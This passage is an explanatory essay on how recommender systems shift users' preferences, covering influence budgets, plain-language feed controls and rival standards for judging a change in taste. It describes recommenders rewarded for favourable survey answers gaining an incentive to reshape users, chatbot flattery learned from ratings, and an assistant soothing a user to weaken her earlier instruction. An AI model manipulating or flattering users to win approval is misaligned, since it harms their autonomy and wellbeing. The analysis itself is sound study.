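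*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who try to limit the drift in their own opinions. They click less often whenever they notice that their opinion has moved too far from where it began, and eventually stop clicking if the recommendations and their friends' opinions remain far enough from that starting point. This limits the drift, but only because the model assumes that people can tell how far their opinions have moved and that opinions tend to return to where they began once people stop clicking.

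### Limiting the amount of influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that any system will influence its users and propose a budget for how much. They compare the user's expected preferences under a new policy with those under a baseline policy. If d(t) is the distance between the two at step t, the policy must satisfy

d(0) + d(1) + … + d(T) ≤ B

d(t) ≤ δ at every step

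B is the total budget, and δ is the largest distance from the baseline allowed at any one time. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences change. As written, it prevents preferences from ever moving more than δ from the baseline, even slowly, but allows them to move that far in a single step.

The first limit counts a lasting change again at every step. A permanent shift of 0.1 uses up 0.1 of the budget each time, so a budget of 5 runs out after 50 steps. This would catch a slow slide into extremism, but also a lasting love of reading. The formula compares expected preferences, so a feed that was equally likely to push someone to the left or to the right could appear to have no effect.

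Kanwal and Tran's proposal is a theoretical sketch that they have not tested. They leave open the size of the budget, the measure of distance and the baseline, though they say the baseline should depend on the system's purpose. For an educational system, it might be what a student would come to value with a human tutor.

### Asking users

Platforms can also ask people what they want instead of inferring it from clicks. On October 13, 2026, Facebook introduced controls that let users describe their interests in their own words and add or remove them through a chatbot prompt (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Threads, also owned by Meta, has a similar feature, but requests expire after three days so that people can follow an event without permanently changing their feed (PPC Land, *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*).

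People can use such requests to express what their clicks don't show, such as wanting to stop watching something they keep clicking on. But a request may not fully determine what the system recommends. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, notes that Facebook combines users' instructions with its existing signals, so it is unclear what happens when someone asks for fewer disaster videos and then watches one. Instagram lets people reset their recommendations, but immediately starts learning from their behaviour again.

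Trattner, who researches news recommenders, argues that if a user pauses a topic for a month, the pause should last the full month even if the user clicks on a related article. Researchers could test this by checking whether a paused topic comes back early. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain how users can influence their recommendations, and the largest platforms must offer an option that does not use profiling. The Act does not give users a general right to a full reset.

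Controls do little for people who never open the settings. A recommender can also change what people ask for, which is a more basic problem. In the two-item example, a newcomer who knows only the serial's title might request more explainers but would request more serials after one episode. If the system's reward includes favourable survey answers, it also has an incentive to change users so that they give them. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe flattery by chatbots similarly, because training on people's ratings rewards whatever persuades them to approve.

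### Which preferences should count?

All these methods need a standard for judging a change, and three cases show how difficult it is to choose one. In the first, a recommender persuades a thriller reader to try harder novels, and after a dozen she prefers them to thrillers. In the second, it gradually replaces a compulsive gambler's betting videos with other content, and after a year he has lost interest in betting. The third is the user who becomes a conspiracy theorist.

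One argument for judging a recommender by users' initial preferences is that the new system cannot have shaped them. But by this standard, all three changes count against the recommender, and it should have kept the reader on thrillers and the gambler on betting videos. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Earlier recommenders have also partly shaped many users' "initial" preferences. The 2022 paper includes a method for estimating what someone wanted before the recorded interactions began, but it works only as far back as the logs go.

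Following someone's initial preferences can even require changing them. The 2024 paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served his initial preferences would push him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he would be unhappy.

A natural-drift baseline accounts for the changes people would undergo anyway, so it counts only the system's own contribution. However, the reader might never have picked up a hard novel unprompted, and the gambler might have got worse, so helping either of them would count as a deviation from the baseline. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for addiction. It is also unclear what "no intervention" means for someone who would otherwise be using a different app.

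Later endorsement gives what most people would consider the right answer for the reader and the gambler, who are both glad of the change and now know what the alternative is like. But by this standard the conspiracy theorist's change is also acceptable, because the conspiracy theorist is glad of it too. The standard gives a system more freedom to manipulate than any of the others, since only the person's approval after the change counts, not their earlier objections.

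All three changes therefore count against the recommender when judged by initial preferences or natural drift, but are acceptable when judged by later endorsement. Carroll and colleagues explain that a better formula may not help, because two cases can have the same mathematical structure, with the same ratings before and after, and still seem different once we know what the change was. Judging them requires information that the ratings do not contain, such as whether the influence worked through falsehoods.

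Kanwal and Tran add some of this information by combining later endorsement with the influence budget and a rule that the system must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate. This could exclude the conspiracy videos, but it would not necessarily prevent the system from turning a keen gardener into an equally keen gambler, who might understand the odds.

The 2024 paper also considers a much stricter rule, which permits a policy only if every version of the person the system could produce would rate it at least as highly as having no system. In many cases, only doing nothing satisfies this rule. The rule protects the man from conspiracy videos, but it also forbids recommending the hard novels if the thriller reader would prefer no recommendations to those novels.

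People also have preferences about their own preferences. A gambler may click on betting videos every night and wish he didn't want to, and a reader may have asked for something more demanding. In such cases, a shift in taste away from betting or towards more demanding reading serves a wish they already had, and a recommender could learn of that wish through a survey or a written request.

This does not help when people change their minds about the request. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman with health problems who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and who later tells it to ignore that instruction and order a burger. Under Trattner's rule for feeds, her clicks would not override the first instruction, but she could deliberately cancel it. It is less clear that she should be able to cancel it so easily if the assistant has spent the months in between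 soothing her worries about her health.
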